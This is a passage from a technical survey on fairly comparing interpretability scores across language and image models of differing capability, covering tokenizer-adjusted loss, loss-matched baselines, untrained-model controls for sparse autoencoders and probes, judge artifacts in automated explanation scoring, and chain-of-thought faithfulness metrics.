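Suppose one model has a loss of 2.8 nats per token and averages 4.4 bytes per token, while another has a loss of 2.6 nats per token and averages 3.9 bytes. The first has $2.8 / (0.693 \times 4.4) = 0.92$ bits per byte and the second has $2.6 / (0.693 \times 3.9) = 0.96$, so the first is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token. Token counts aren't directly comparable either, since 20 billion tokens are 88 billion bytes of text for the first model and 78 billion for the second.

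Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte can't be compared directly across tokenizers. The common view is that it can, and *Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls it "directly comparable across tokenisers". An untrained model that gives every token the same probability scores the number of tokens per byte times $\log_2 V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. A bigger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. For two released tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, the untrained scores differ by 0.88 bits per byte, almost as much as the whole score of either model in the example above. The untrained score depends on the tokenizer because common strings become single tokens, so even a uniform guess over tokens favours common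 text.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that if two tokenizers' untrained models make different predictions, no metric can do all three of the following: score those models equally, give identical predictions identical scores, and give the best score only to the true distribution of the text. Bits per byte has the last two properties but not the first. It correctly measures how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text, but not how much the model learned.

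That difference shows up in trained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied a 24-layer design that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. Across these models, the correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on a maths test. A good predictor of skill would have a correlation close to −1. The benchmark scores were noisy, which weakens any correlation, but the least noisy test, grammar, had the weakest correlation.

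Schaeffer and Koyejo also re-examined an alternative metric that adjusts for each token's frequency. Other researchers had supported it with a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across models of different sizes. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. Nearly all of the agreement had arisen because bigger models do better on both metrics. Bits per byte is still the right conversion for models that already exist, but a group that trains its own baseline should give it B's tokenizer to avoid the problem.

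### Does equal loss mean equal capability?

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make the best case for holding loss equal, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Plots of benchmark performance against loss followed the same curve for models of different sizes. On two exam benchmarks and two sets of maths problems, every model scored at about chance until its loss fell to roughly 2.2, and then improved. All of these models had the same training text, tokenizer and architecture, and Du and colleagues say they did not study fundamentally different architectures.

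Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found the opposite in a simpler setting. They generated artificial text from known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they nearly reached it. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a hidden property of the text from each model's activations. At almost the same loss, the probe was more accurate on larger models than on smaller ones, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the dataset. In another test they trained two models of equal size, one normally and one with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. The first had a loss of 3.204 and a probe accuracy of 89.9%, and the second had a loss of 3.206 and a probe accuracy of 83.1%. The probe did worst, at 71.2%, when it was given only the true probabilities, even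 though a model that represented nothing else would have the lowest possible loss.

The two results are compatible. Du and colleagues measured what models output in response to a prompt, using models whose loss was still far from the lowest possible. Liu, Xie and colleagues measured what someone could extract from the activations, or obtain by training the model further, once the loss had almost stopped falling. They had to use artificial text because reaching that point on real text takes too much computation. Interpretability scores also measure the activations, and k-sparse probing is nearly the same test as the one Liu, Xie and colleagues ran on them. Equal loss is therefore a fair control for how well two models predict, but it gives no reason to expect their internals to be alike, so a loss-matched comparison can still show a difference in interpretability.

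Later work mostly supports using loss as a control if the models were trained on the same data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to fit curves relating loss on general text to loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions. The curves hardly moved when they changed the model's size or switched from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Changing the training data moved them a lot. One Mamba model trained on general web pages and another trained on educational web pages had almost the same average loss over five collections of text (3.61 and 3.63), but their losses on the benchmark answers were 4.75 and 3.88. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited dataset and again found a single curve. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared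 public models from different developers and found that models with equal loss per character could perform differently on the same task.

Training settings can also affect what a model can learn next. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, in a model with 1 billion parameters. The usual value gave a loss of 2.609. Two higher values gave worse losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but those models did noticeably better after further training on specific tasks. Many designs that aim for interpretability also constrain the parameters or activations, so they might have a similar advantage that the loss doesn't reflect.

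Matching on benchmark accuracy is normal for image classifiers and suits anyone who needs a particular skill, but it works badly for small language models. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, a model with a loss of 2.3 and one with a loss of 3.0 would both get about 25% on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, which is chance level. Matching on that score favours the weaker model because the score doesn't show how weak it is. Accuracy is imprecise even above chance. At 50% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) started with ten benchmarks for models with 150 million parameters and dropped five that gave no useful signal. The other five were too noisy to separate similar methods. For models of this size, which are common in interpretability research, it makes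 more sense to match on loss and report a few benchmarks as a check.

### From one pair of models to a frontier

A group that wants to measure the design effect properly could proceed like this:

1. Use the same training data, tokenizer, validation text and scoring method for both designs, and spend similar effort on tuning each.
2. Train a family of ordinary models, for example five sizes with three token budgets each. Let every run finish its own learning-rate schedule, and choose the range so that some models are better than B and some are worse.
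3. Measure the loss and the interpretability score of each model. Plotting one against the other gives the baseline curve, or two curves if size and training time turn out to have different effects.
4. Read off the ordinary design's score at B's loss, and subtract it from B's score.
5. Repeat with several random seeds, which set the starting parameters and usually the order of the data, for both designs.
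6. Do the same for several versions of B, with different sizes and different strengths of whatever is meant to make it interpretable.

For step 4, a straight line between neighbouring models is usually enough. If ordinary models with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ on either side of $L_B$ have scores $I_1$ and $I_2$, then

$$\hat{I}_A(L_B) = I_1 + \frac{L_B - L_1}{L_2 - L_1}\,(I_2 - I_1).$$

Suppose ordinary models score 0.56 at a loss of 3.2 and 0.60 at 3.4. Linear interpolation gives 0.58 at 3.3. If B scores 0.62 at that loss, the design effect is 0.04.

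Whether the difference of 0.04 could be chance depends on the number of seeds and how much scores vary between them. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02. With one seed per model, the standard error of the design effect is about 0.024, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. With three seeds, the standard error falls to 0.014. Variation in the loss matters much less. The losses of Wael's models varied by only 0.001 to 0.003 over three seeds, which would shift the estimate by less than 0.001 on a baseline curve as flat as this one.

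Step 6 produces a cloud of points for each design, and the best summary is the frontier. For a design $X$, it is the highest score among all models of that design whose loss is no worse than $L$:

$$F_X(L) = \max \{\, I : \text{a model of design } X \text{ has score } I \text{ and loss} \le L \,\}.$$

Comparing $F_B$ with $F_A$, rather than comparing single models, shows whether B's lead holds at every loss or disappears as models improve. It also uses the better of the two weakened baselines. If the small model scores 0.58 and the early checkpoint scores 0.45, B has to beat 0.58. This is the right test for someone choosing a model, but a scientist who wants to know why the scores differ should also look at the separate curves.

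A frontier keeps only the best scores, so it favors the design with more training runs. If a group trains 30 versions of B and 3 of A at about the same loss, and only luck separates the scores (with a standard deviation of 0.02), B's best will beat A's best by about 0.024 on average. The group should give both designs the same number of attempts and rescore the winners with fresh seeds. It should also report the resources used for each point. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting quality against every available measure of resource use, and doing the same for frontiers would show whether B is ahead only when it has more compute.

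### When the two designs share no range of loss

New designs are often so much worse at prediction that every version of B has a higher loss than every available ordinary model. Training smaller ordinary models, or training them for less time, fixes this and usually takes little compute. It stops working when the ordinary model becomes too weak for the score to make sense, for example when the score is meant to measure the circuit for closing a quotation mark and the model can't close one.

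Scaling B up until it overlaps with the baseline is better, though it takes more compute, because it tests the design at a level of capability that people might use. This isn't always possible. By the original Chinchilla formula, an ordinary model with fewer than about 66 million parameters would never reach a loss of 2.58, however much data it was trained on, and a new design may have a much larger minimum size.

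The remaining option is to extend one of the curves beyond the measured models. This is risky even for loss, and interpretability scores have no agreed formula to extend. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well fitted formulas predict the loss of models left out of the fit. For one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was 0.77 for models inside the fitted range, 1.48 for larger models, 1.98 for longer training and 2.46 far outside the range. When the fit used only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the error rose from 2.5 inside the range to 9.8 far outside it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on such formulas, found that reasonable choices about setup and fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

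A group that can't close the gap in loss may still be able to put an upper limit on the design effect. Suppose the ordinary models have losses from 2.8 to 3.2, and their scores rise steadily with loss, reaching 0.56 at 3.2. B scores 0.62 at a loss of 3.6. If the ordinary scores don't drop as loss increases from 3.2 to 3.6, the ordinary design would score at least 0.56 at B's loss, so the design effect is at most 0.06. If B had scored 0.55, the same assumption would rule out any benefit from B's design at that loss.

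## How the measuring method can favour one model over another

We can estimate a design effect only if a score of 0.60 means the same thing for both designs. Every score comes from a measuring tool, such as a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a language model that judges explanations. A tool can give one model a higher score for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. The easiest way to check for this is to use the tool on an untrained model.

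### Scores for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions of each that had learned little or nothing. One version was the model before its first training step. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in some cases keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random vectors in place of its embeddings, so that two occurrences of the same token had unrelated vectors.

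The researchers trained autoencoders on each version's activations, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test an explanation of each feature. The main score was fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. On standard autoencoder measures such as reconstruction quality, most random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control.

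Random networks can score this well because they still carry information about which token they received. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. A feature like this is easy to explain, but it responds to the word regardless of its meaning.

Heap and colleagues could detect the difference with another measure, token-distribution entropy. Take the passages that activate a feature most, and let $p_t$ be the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

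$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Some of the trained model's features had both high entropy and a high explanation score, meaning they responded to many different tokens for a reason the judge could describe. Entropy is not enough by itself, though, because the control had consistently high entropy but its explanations didn't work.

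So a high automated explanation score alone is not evidence that training produced the features. This doesn't mean the features of trained models are uninteresting, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that they are. They tested one model family with one explaining model. They also cite earlier work in which trained and random models differed clearly, on one-layer transformers and on models that play chess.

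Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control, including the untrained ones. A study that finds larger models more interpretable could therefore be reporting a trend that has nothing to do with learning. Part of the cause may be that the autoencoders had 64 features for every dimension of the model, so larger models also got more features.

Each model therefore needs its own untrained baseline. Suppose model A scores 0.80 when trained and 0.74 when untrained, and model B scores 0.82 and 0.79. B has the higher score, but A gained twice as much from training. The difference is still a rough measure, because training might replace features for single words with abstract ones that are equally easy to explain. The difference would then be zero even though the model had learned a great deal. Reporting both scores is better than reporting only the difference.

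Another kind of baseline keeps the trained model and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such baselines with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They fixed at random either the direction each feature stands for or the pattern of activations that switches it on. In a less strict version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 on automated explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model.

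The softer version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Still, if fully training the autoencoder adds only 0.03 to the explanation score, a gain of 0.03 from a new model design is hard to interpret.

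Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. Many of the features a more capable model adds are rare, so an autoencoder may miss the ones that distinguish that model from a weaker one.

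### Baselines for probes and lenses

Probes have a similar problem, because a probe can get a high score by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 used for parts of speech. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

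A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy may only reflect a greater capacity to memorise. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the order of two ELMo layers. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The choice of measure could also reverse a comparison between two models.

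Two later papers give reasons not to treat selectivity as the true score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language because it requires pure memorisation. In the control task "love" always has the same tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. The control therefore measures the model as well as the probe. A model that makes word identity easier to read will have lower selectivity than another that represents grammar equally well.

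k-sparse probing needs a control for a different reason. A wider model has more neurons to search, so its best neuron is more likely to match a concept by luck. Repeating the search with shuffled labels, or on an untrained copy, would show how much this matters.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that an improved tool can raise the score of randomly shuffled weights too. The older tool, the logit lens, multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the vector favours. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned for each layer. They scored both the model's weights and a randomly shuffled version by measuring how similar in meaning the top tokens for each vector were.

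For one set of weights in a small Pythia model, the score rose from 0.116 under the logit lens to 0.167 under the tuned lens. For the shuffled weights, it rose from 0.070 to 0.116. The score for the real weights therefore improved by 0.050, but the gap between real and random weights grew by only 0.004. In Belrose and colleagues' results, this gap was larger under the tuned lens for five of the eight kinds of vector they tested and smaller for three, although they describe it as consistently larger. The random score under the tuned lens also varied from 0.116 to 0.153 between kinds, so a single random baseline can't be used for all of them.

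### Settings of the autoencoder

Researchers who use autoencoders to compare models have to choose the dictionary width, which is the total number of features, and how many features can be active at once. The same choices don't suit every model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture. With 32 active features, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. If two models get dictionaries of equal width, the larger one will tend to be reconstructed less accurately. Giving the larger model a wider dictionary may fix this but introduces another difference, as in the Pythia experiments.

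For GPT-4 itself, they fitted a formula for the error with $n$ features in total and $k$ active:

$$E = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Always predicting the average activation would give an error of 1. For an autoencoder with 131,072 features, 32 of them active, the formula gives an error of 0.42. Allowing 128 active features reduces the error to 0.34. Keeping 32 active and multiplying the total number of features by 128 instead reduces it to 0.30. The model is the same in each case, so these differences come entirely from the autoencoder.

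Changing a setting can also improve one score while worsening another. In the same study, having more features active made it harder to explain a feature by the token patterns that activate it, but generally easier to find a feature for a known concept. A researcher could therefore make either of two models look better by choosing the settings and the score.

Matching on reconstruction error alone doesn't make the comparison fair. An infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, by giving every possible activation its own feature, but it would explain nothing. A fairer approach is to train autoencoders with several widths and several numbers of active features on each model, compare the models at equal error and sparsity, and report the width each one needed.

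The usual average can also favour one model, because it counts every feature equally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the activations were systematically less interpretable than the others. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. If one model relies more heavily on a few such features, the average will make it look more interpretable than it is in use.

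### How much damage does the reconstruction do?

Researchers often check an autoencoder by putting its reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activations. The model then predicts somewhat worse. To put the damage on a common scale, they compare it with the effect of ablation, which here means setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

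$L_{\text{patched}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than zeros would.

This scale can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the reconstruction raises a strong model's loss from 3.0 to 3.3 nats, and ablation raises it to 9.0. The loss recovered is $5.7/6.0 = 0.95$. For a weaker model, the reconstruction raises the loss from 4.0 to 4.2 and ablation raises it to 6.0, so the loss recovered is $1.8/2.0 = 0.90$. The weaker model scores lower even though its reconstruction raised the loss by only 0.2 nats, compared with 0.3 for the strong model.

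Most of this difference comes from how much each model's loss rises when its activations are replaced with zeros, which has nothing to do with the autoencoder. Capability also has a small direct effect. If both models had an ablated loss of 9.0 and the autoencoder raised each model's loss by 0.3 nats, the strong model would score 0.95 and the weak one 0.94, because a lower original loss makes the denominator larger.

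A reconstruction can score high on this scale and still make the model much worse. The largest autoencoder that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained on GPT-4, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They recommend reporting this equivalent compute instead.

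We can apply their idea to the two models above, using the original Chinchilla formula. If developers divide compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls in proportion to $C^{-0.154}$. The share of compute that remains after the damage is then

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{original}} - 1.69}{L_{\text{patched}} - 1.69}\right)^{6.5}.$$

This gives 26% for the strong model and 58% for the weak one, the opposite ranking from loss recovered. Equivalent compute depends on capability too. If the strong model had also lost only 0.2 nats, it would have kept 40% of its compute, still less than the weak model, because the same improvement takes more compute when the loss is already lower. The conversion also requires a scaling curve for each design, which a new architecture may not have.

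Some 2026 work on circuits matches on replacement fidelity instead. Researchers adjust each method until its replacement preserves the model's output equally well, then compare how many units and connections the circuits need. This works well for comparing two methods on one model. To compare two different models, researchers still have to decide whether equal fidelity means equal nats, equal loss recovered or equal compute. Even at equal fidelity, a pruned circuit may not work the way the full model does.

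### One judge for two models

Researchers who use automated explanation scores normally have the same language model explain and judge every feature. This keeps the judge constant, but one model's features may be harder for it to explain than the other's. A weak model's feature might respond to the word "contract", while a stronger model's feature responds to a legal distinction that only a specialist could name. If the judge can't put that distinction into words, the stronger model gets a low score, even though an expert might understand the feature immediately. OpenAI's neuron explanations worked poorly for larger models, perhaps because the neurons were less interpretable, or perhaps because GPT-4 couldn't describe them.

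The error can also go the other way, and a model with very specific features could get a higher score than its explanations justify. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score, because the score depends mostly on covering the cases where the feature is active, and false alarms barely lower it. They warn that this failure gets worse as features become more specific.

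Rare features may effectively go untested. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to two unrelated things, Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no example of either, in which case the judge would not see that the feature has two meanings.

Researchers can check for these problems by scoring both models again with a stronger judge. If the gap between the models shrinks, the weaker judge probably caused some of it. If it doesn't, both judges may still fail on the same features, so it helps to have people describe a sample of the features. Tasks done by people need a baseline for each model, since the chance level can differ between models.

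### Scoring an explanation without reading it

A judge can sometimes pick the right answer from the way the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Each test has correct passages, with marks on the tokens where the feature is active, and incorrect passages, with marks on other tokens. Incorrect passages have more marks because the software bases their number on how many tokens are active at all, whereas in correct passages it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the strongest activation. For GPT-2 features, correct passages had 1.9 marks on average and incorrect ones had 3.6.

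A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in an incorrect passage, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the explanations. On 500 further features, a similar rule that wasn't given that number in advance scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. That second rule's result was inconclusive on a much smaller set of Gemma tests.

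High simulation scores are also possible without an explanation. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of them peak at the ninth token. Predicting activation only at the ninth token gives a correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

The language models don't seem to have relied on counting marks. When Chen removed the cues from the marks, one judge's average score didn't change, and neither did the one published difference between dictionaries that could be rechecked. In a separate test on passages cut at random points, another judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right explanation and at 0.013 when it had one from a different feature. So the explanations carry information, and Chen does not conclude that published rankings are wrong. The finding concerns the level of a score. A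 rule can get a fuzzing score of 0.97 by counting marks, so 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds.

These shortcuts could still distort a comparison if a judge learned to use them. Chen trained a small judge on the stored passages without the explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same judge trained with the explanations. The cues also differ between models. For Gemma features, correct passages had 9.2 marks on average and incorrect ones had 19.9. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score that a rule can get on the same passages without using the explanation. A comparison of two models needs this baseline for both.

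### Written reasoning and accuracy

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps people interpret a model only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they test it indirectly, and the results of some tests depend heavily on how capable the model is.

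In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model hadn't needed the reasoning, and that the reasoning was therefore less likely to be faithful. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight benchmarks, and more often than any other size on six. They concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task.

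High accuracy limits how often reasoning can change a model's answers, which is what the measure counts. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions without reasoning and a share $b$ with it, it must give the same answer on at least a share $a + b - 1$ of them. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% on one easy science test both with and without reasoning, so at least 92% of its answers had to match, whatever role the reasoning played. On a set of algebra problems, it scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so there was no minimum number of matching answers. Its reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the science test and more than 60% of the time on algebra.

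Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of open models. They suspected that weak models often gave the same answer twice just because they preferred a certain letter. To correct for this, they asked each question again without reasoning, with the answer options shuffled, and counted how often the model picked the same letter. They then divided:

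$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

Before this correction, unfaithfulness had almost no linear relationship with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.025$). Afterwards the relationship was strong ($R^2 = 0.740$), and the smallest models no longer looked especially unfaithful. In the Llama 2 family, larger models looked less faithful than smaller ones both before and after the correction. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure is a poor test of faithfulness, not that accurate models reason less faithfully.

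Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. On questions with four options, a model that always picks A scores 1 on the normalised measure, because neither reasoning nor shuffling changes its answer. A model that guesses at random also scores 1, because its answer stays the same a quarter of the time in both cases. A model that is always right gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but after shuffling the right answer has the same letter only a quarter of the time, so it scores 4. The formula therefore gives a perfect model four times the unfaithfulness score of a guesser, although it uses no information about how either one reasons. This makes the $R^2$ of 0.740 less surprising, but strengthens the case against using the measure to compare models of different accuracy.

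Later studies that define faithfulness differently often find the opposite trend. Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from whether the explanation correctly describes what influenced the answer, which they tested in 75 models from 13 families. They inserted a word into a question and, when the word changed the answer, checked whether the explanation mentioned it. On every measure they used, models with higher accuracy were more faithful, as were larger models within a family.

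These tests have baseline problems as well. A model could get a perfect score on the simplest version by repeating the whole question as its explanation. A version based on correlation avoids this, but its result depends on how often the inserted words change the answer, which can differ between models. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed a 72-billion-parameter model's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore designed a score that doesn't depend on this frequency, and it was more strongly related to accuracy than any of their other measures.

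Work from 2026 is divided on whether the trend continues. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own prediction. Success rose 12 points with each doubling in model size, after controlling for dataset, model family and prompt, but the analysis doesn't separate size from accuracy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. Explanations from larger Qwen 3 models helped more, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models. The paper suggests that size stops mattering above a modest level of capability.

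*Lie to Me* (2026) found almost no relationship between faithfulness and active parameters across 12 reasoning models ($R^2 = 0.07$). QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their faithfulness rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. The models were few and came from different developers, so this result can't rule out an effect of size within a family. Still, when two reasoning models are matched on parameters, other differences in their training could have a large effect on the score.

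## Image models: scores against size, accuracy and training time

The effect of a capability gap on an interpretability score depends on the slope of the baseline curve. Several groups have scored enough ordinary image classifiers to give a rough idea of that slope. Even its direction differs between their results, mostly because the groups scored different parts of the models in different ways.

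### Nine models and 767 units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger models or larger datasets make individual units easier to understand. A unit is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel, which applies one detector across the whole image. The study compared nine ImageNet classifiers, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Most had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. Two had first trained on 400 million captioned images using CLIP, which teaches a model to match pictures with their captions.

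Participants did the two-choice task with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs as examples for each unit. In a second condition, the examples were synthetic images, made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit responded strongly. For each model, thirty people judged each of about 84 randomly chosen units. The study collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

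With photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, and few of the differences between models were significant. The models' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible relation to these scores. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. With synthetic images, participants did worse, and their scores fell as the models' accuracy rose. The images may partly explain that decline, because researchers had developed the technique for making them mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the technique's main settings separately for each unit but couldn't revisit every choice in it.

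A ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately misleading images, scored much higher than the ordinary ResNet-50 in the synthetic condition, and significantly higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. Adversarial training is supposed to make synthetic images less noisy, so it may have improved the images more than the interpretability of the units.

Nine similar scores are only weak evidence that the baseline curve is flat. The researchers sized the study to detect differences of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. Scores in their pilot had a standard deviation of 15 points between units, so with 84 units per model, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.3 points. A real difference of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The scores also cover only each unit's strongest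 responses. Performance dropped sharply when the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top.

### A machine score in place of participants

The 2023 experiments cost about $12,000. Testing every unit of several hundred models this way would cost over a billion dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network that predicts how similar two images look to people. They compute the Machine Interpretability Score of a unit as follows:

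1. Find the training images that activate the unit most and least, and build 20 tasks from them. Each task has nine strong examples $E^+$, nine weak examples $E^-$, and two new images, $q^+$ (strong) and $q^-$ (weak).
2. Use DreamSim to compare each new image with all the examples, and average over each set of nine. This gives similarities such as $s(q^+, E^+)$.
3. For each new image, subtract its similarity to the weak examples from its similarity to the strong ones: $\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)$ and $\Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$.
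4. Turn the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, $p = \sigma\big((\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)/0.16\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.
5. Average $p$ over the 20 tasks.

If the strong image has $\Delta_+ = 0.20$ and the weak one has $\Delta_- = -0.10$, then $p = \sigma(1.875) = 0.87$. The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing by it, but multiplying would cap scores at 0.65, and many units score higher. The constant 0.16 is the only number the researchers fitted to human data, using 5% of the units from 2023.

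The score's correlation with the human results is 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units, where noise in the human answers limits any predictor to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score's predictions on units that nobody had tested yet, picking the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. New participants did best on the high-scoring units, worse on random units, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

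### Accuracy and the machine score in 835 classifiers

They then scored more than 70 million units across 835 classifiers. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate models tended to score lower. The paper gives the correlation as −0.50 in one place and −0.54 in another, so accuracy accounts for 25% to 29% of the variance in scores. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 ranks below the ordinary one on this score, which uses photographs. That fits the suspicion that its advantage in 2023 came from better synthetic images.

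The paper also lists the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and score, which gives the frontier for ordinary classifiers. These are some of them:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Machine score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 (a later version) | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

(Two other entries, 0.985 and 0.39, lie far outside the range that the paper gives for all 835 models and are probably misprints.)

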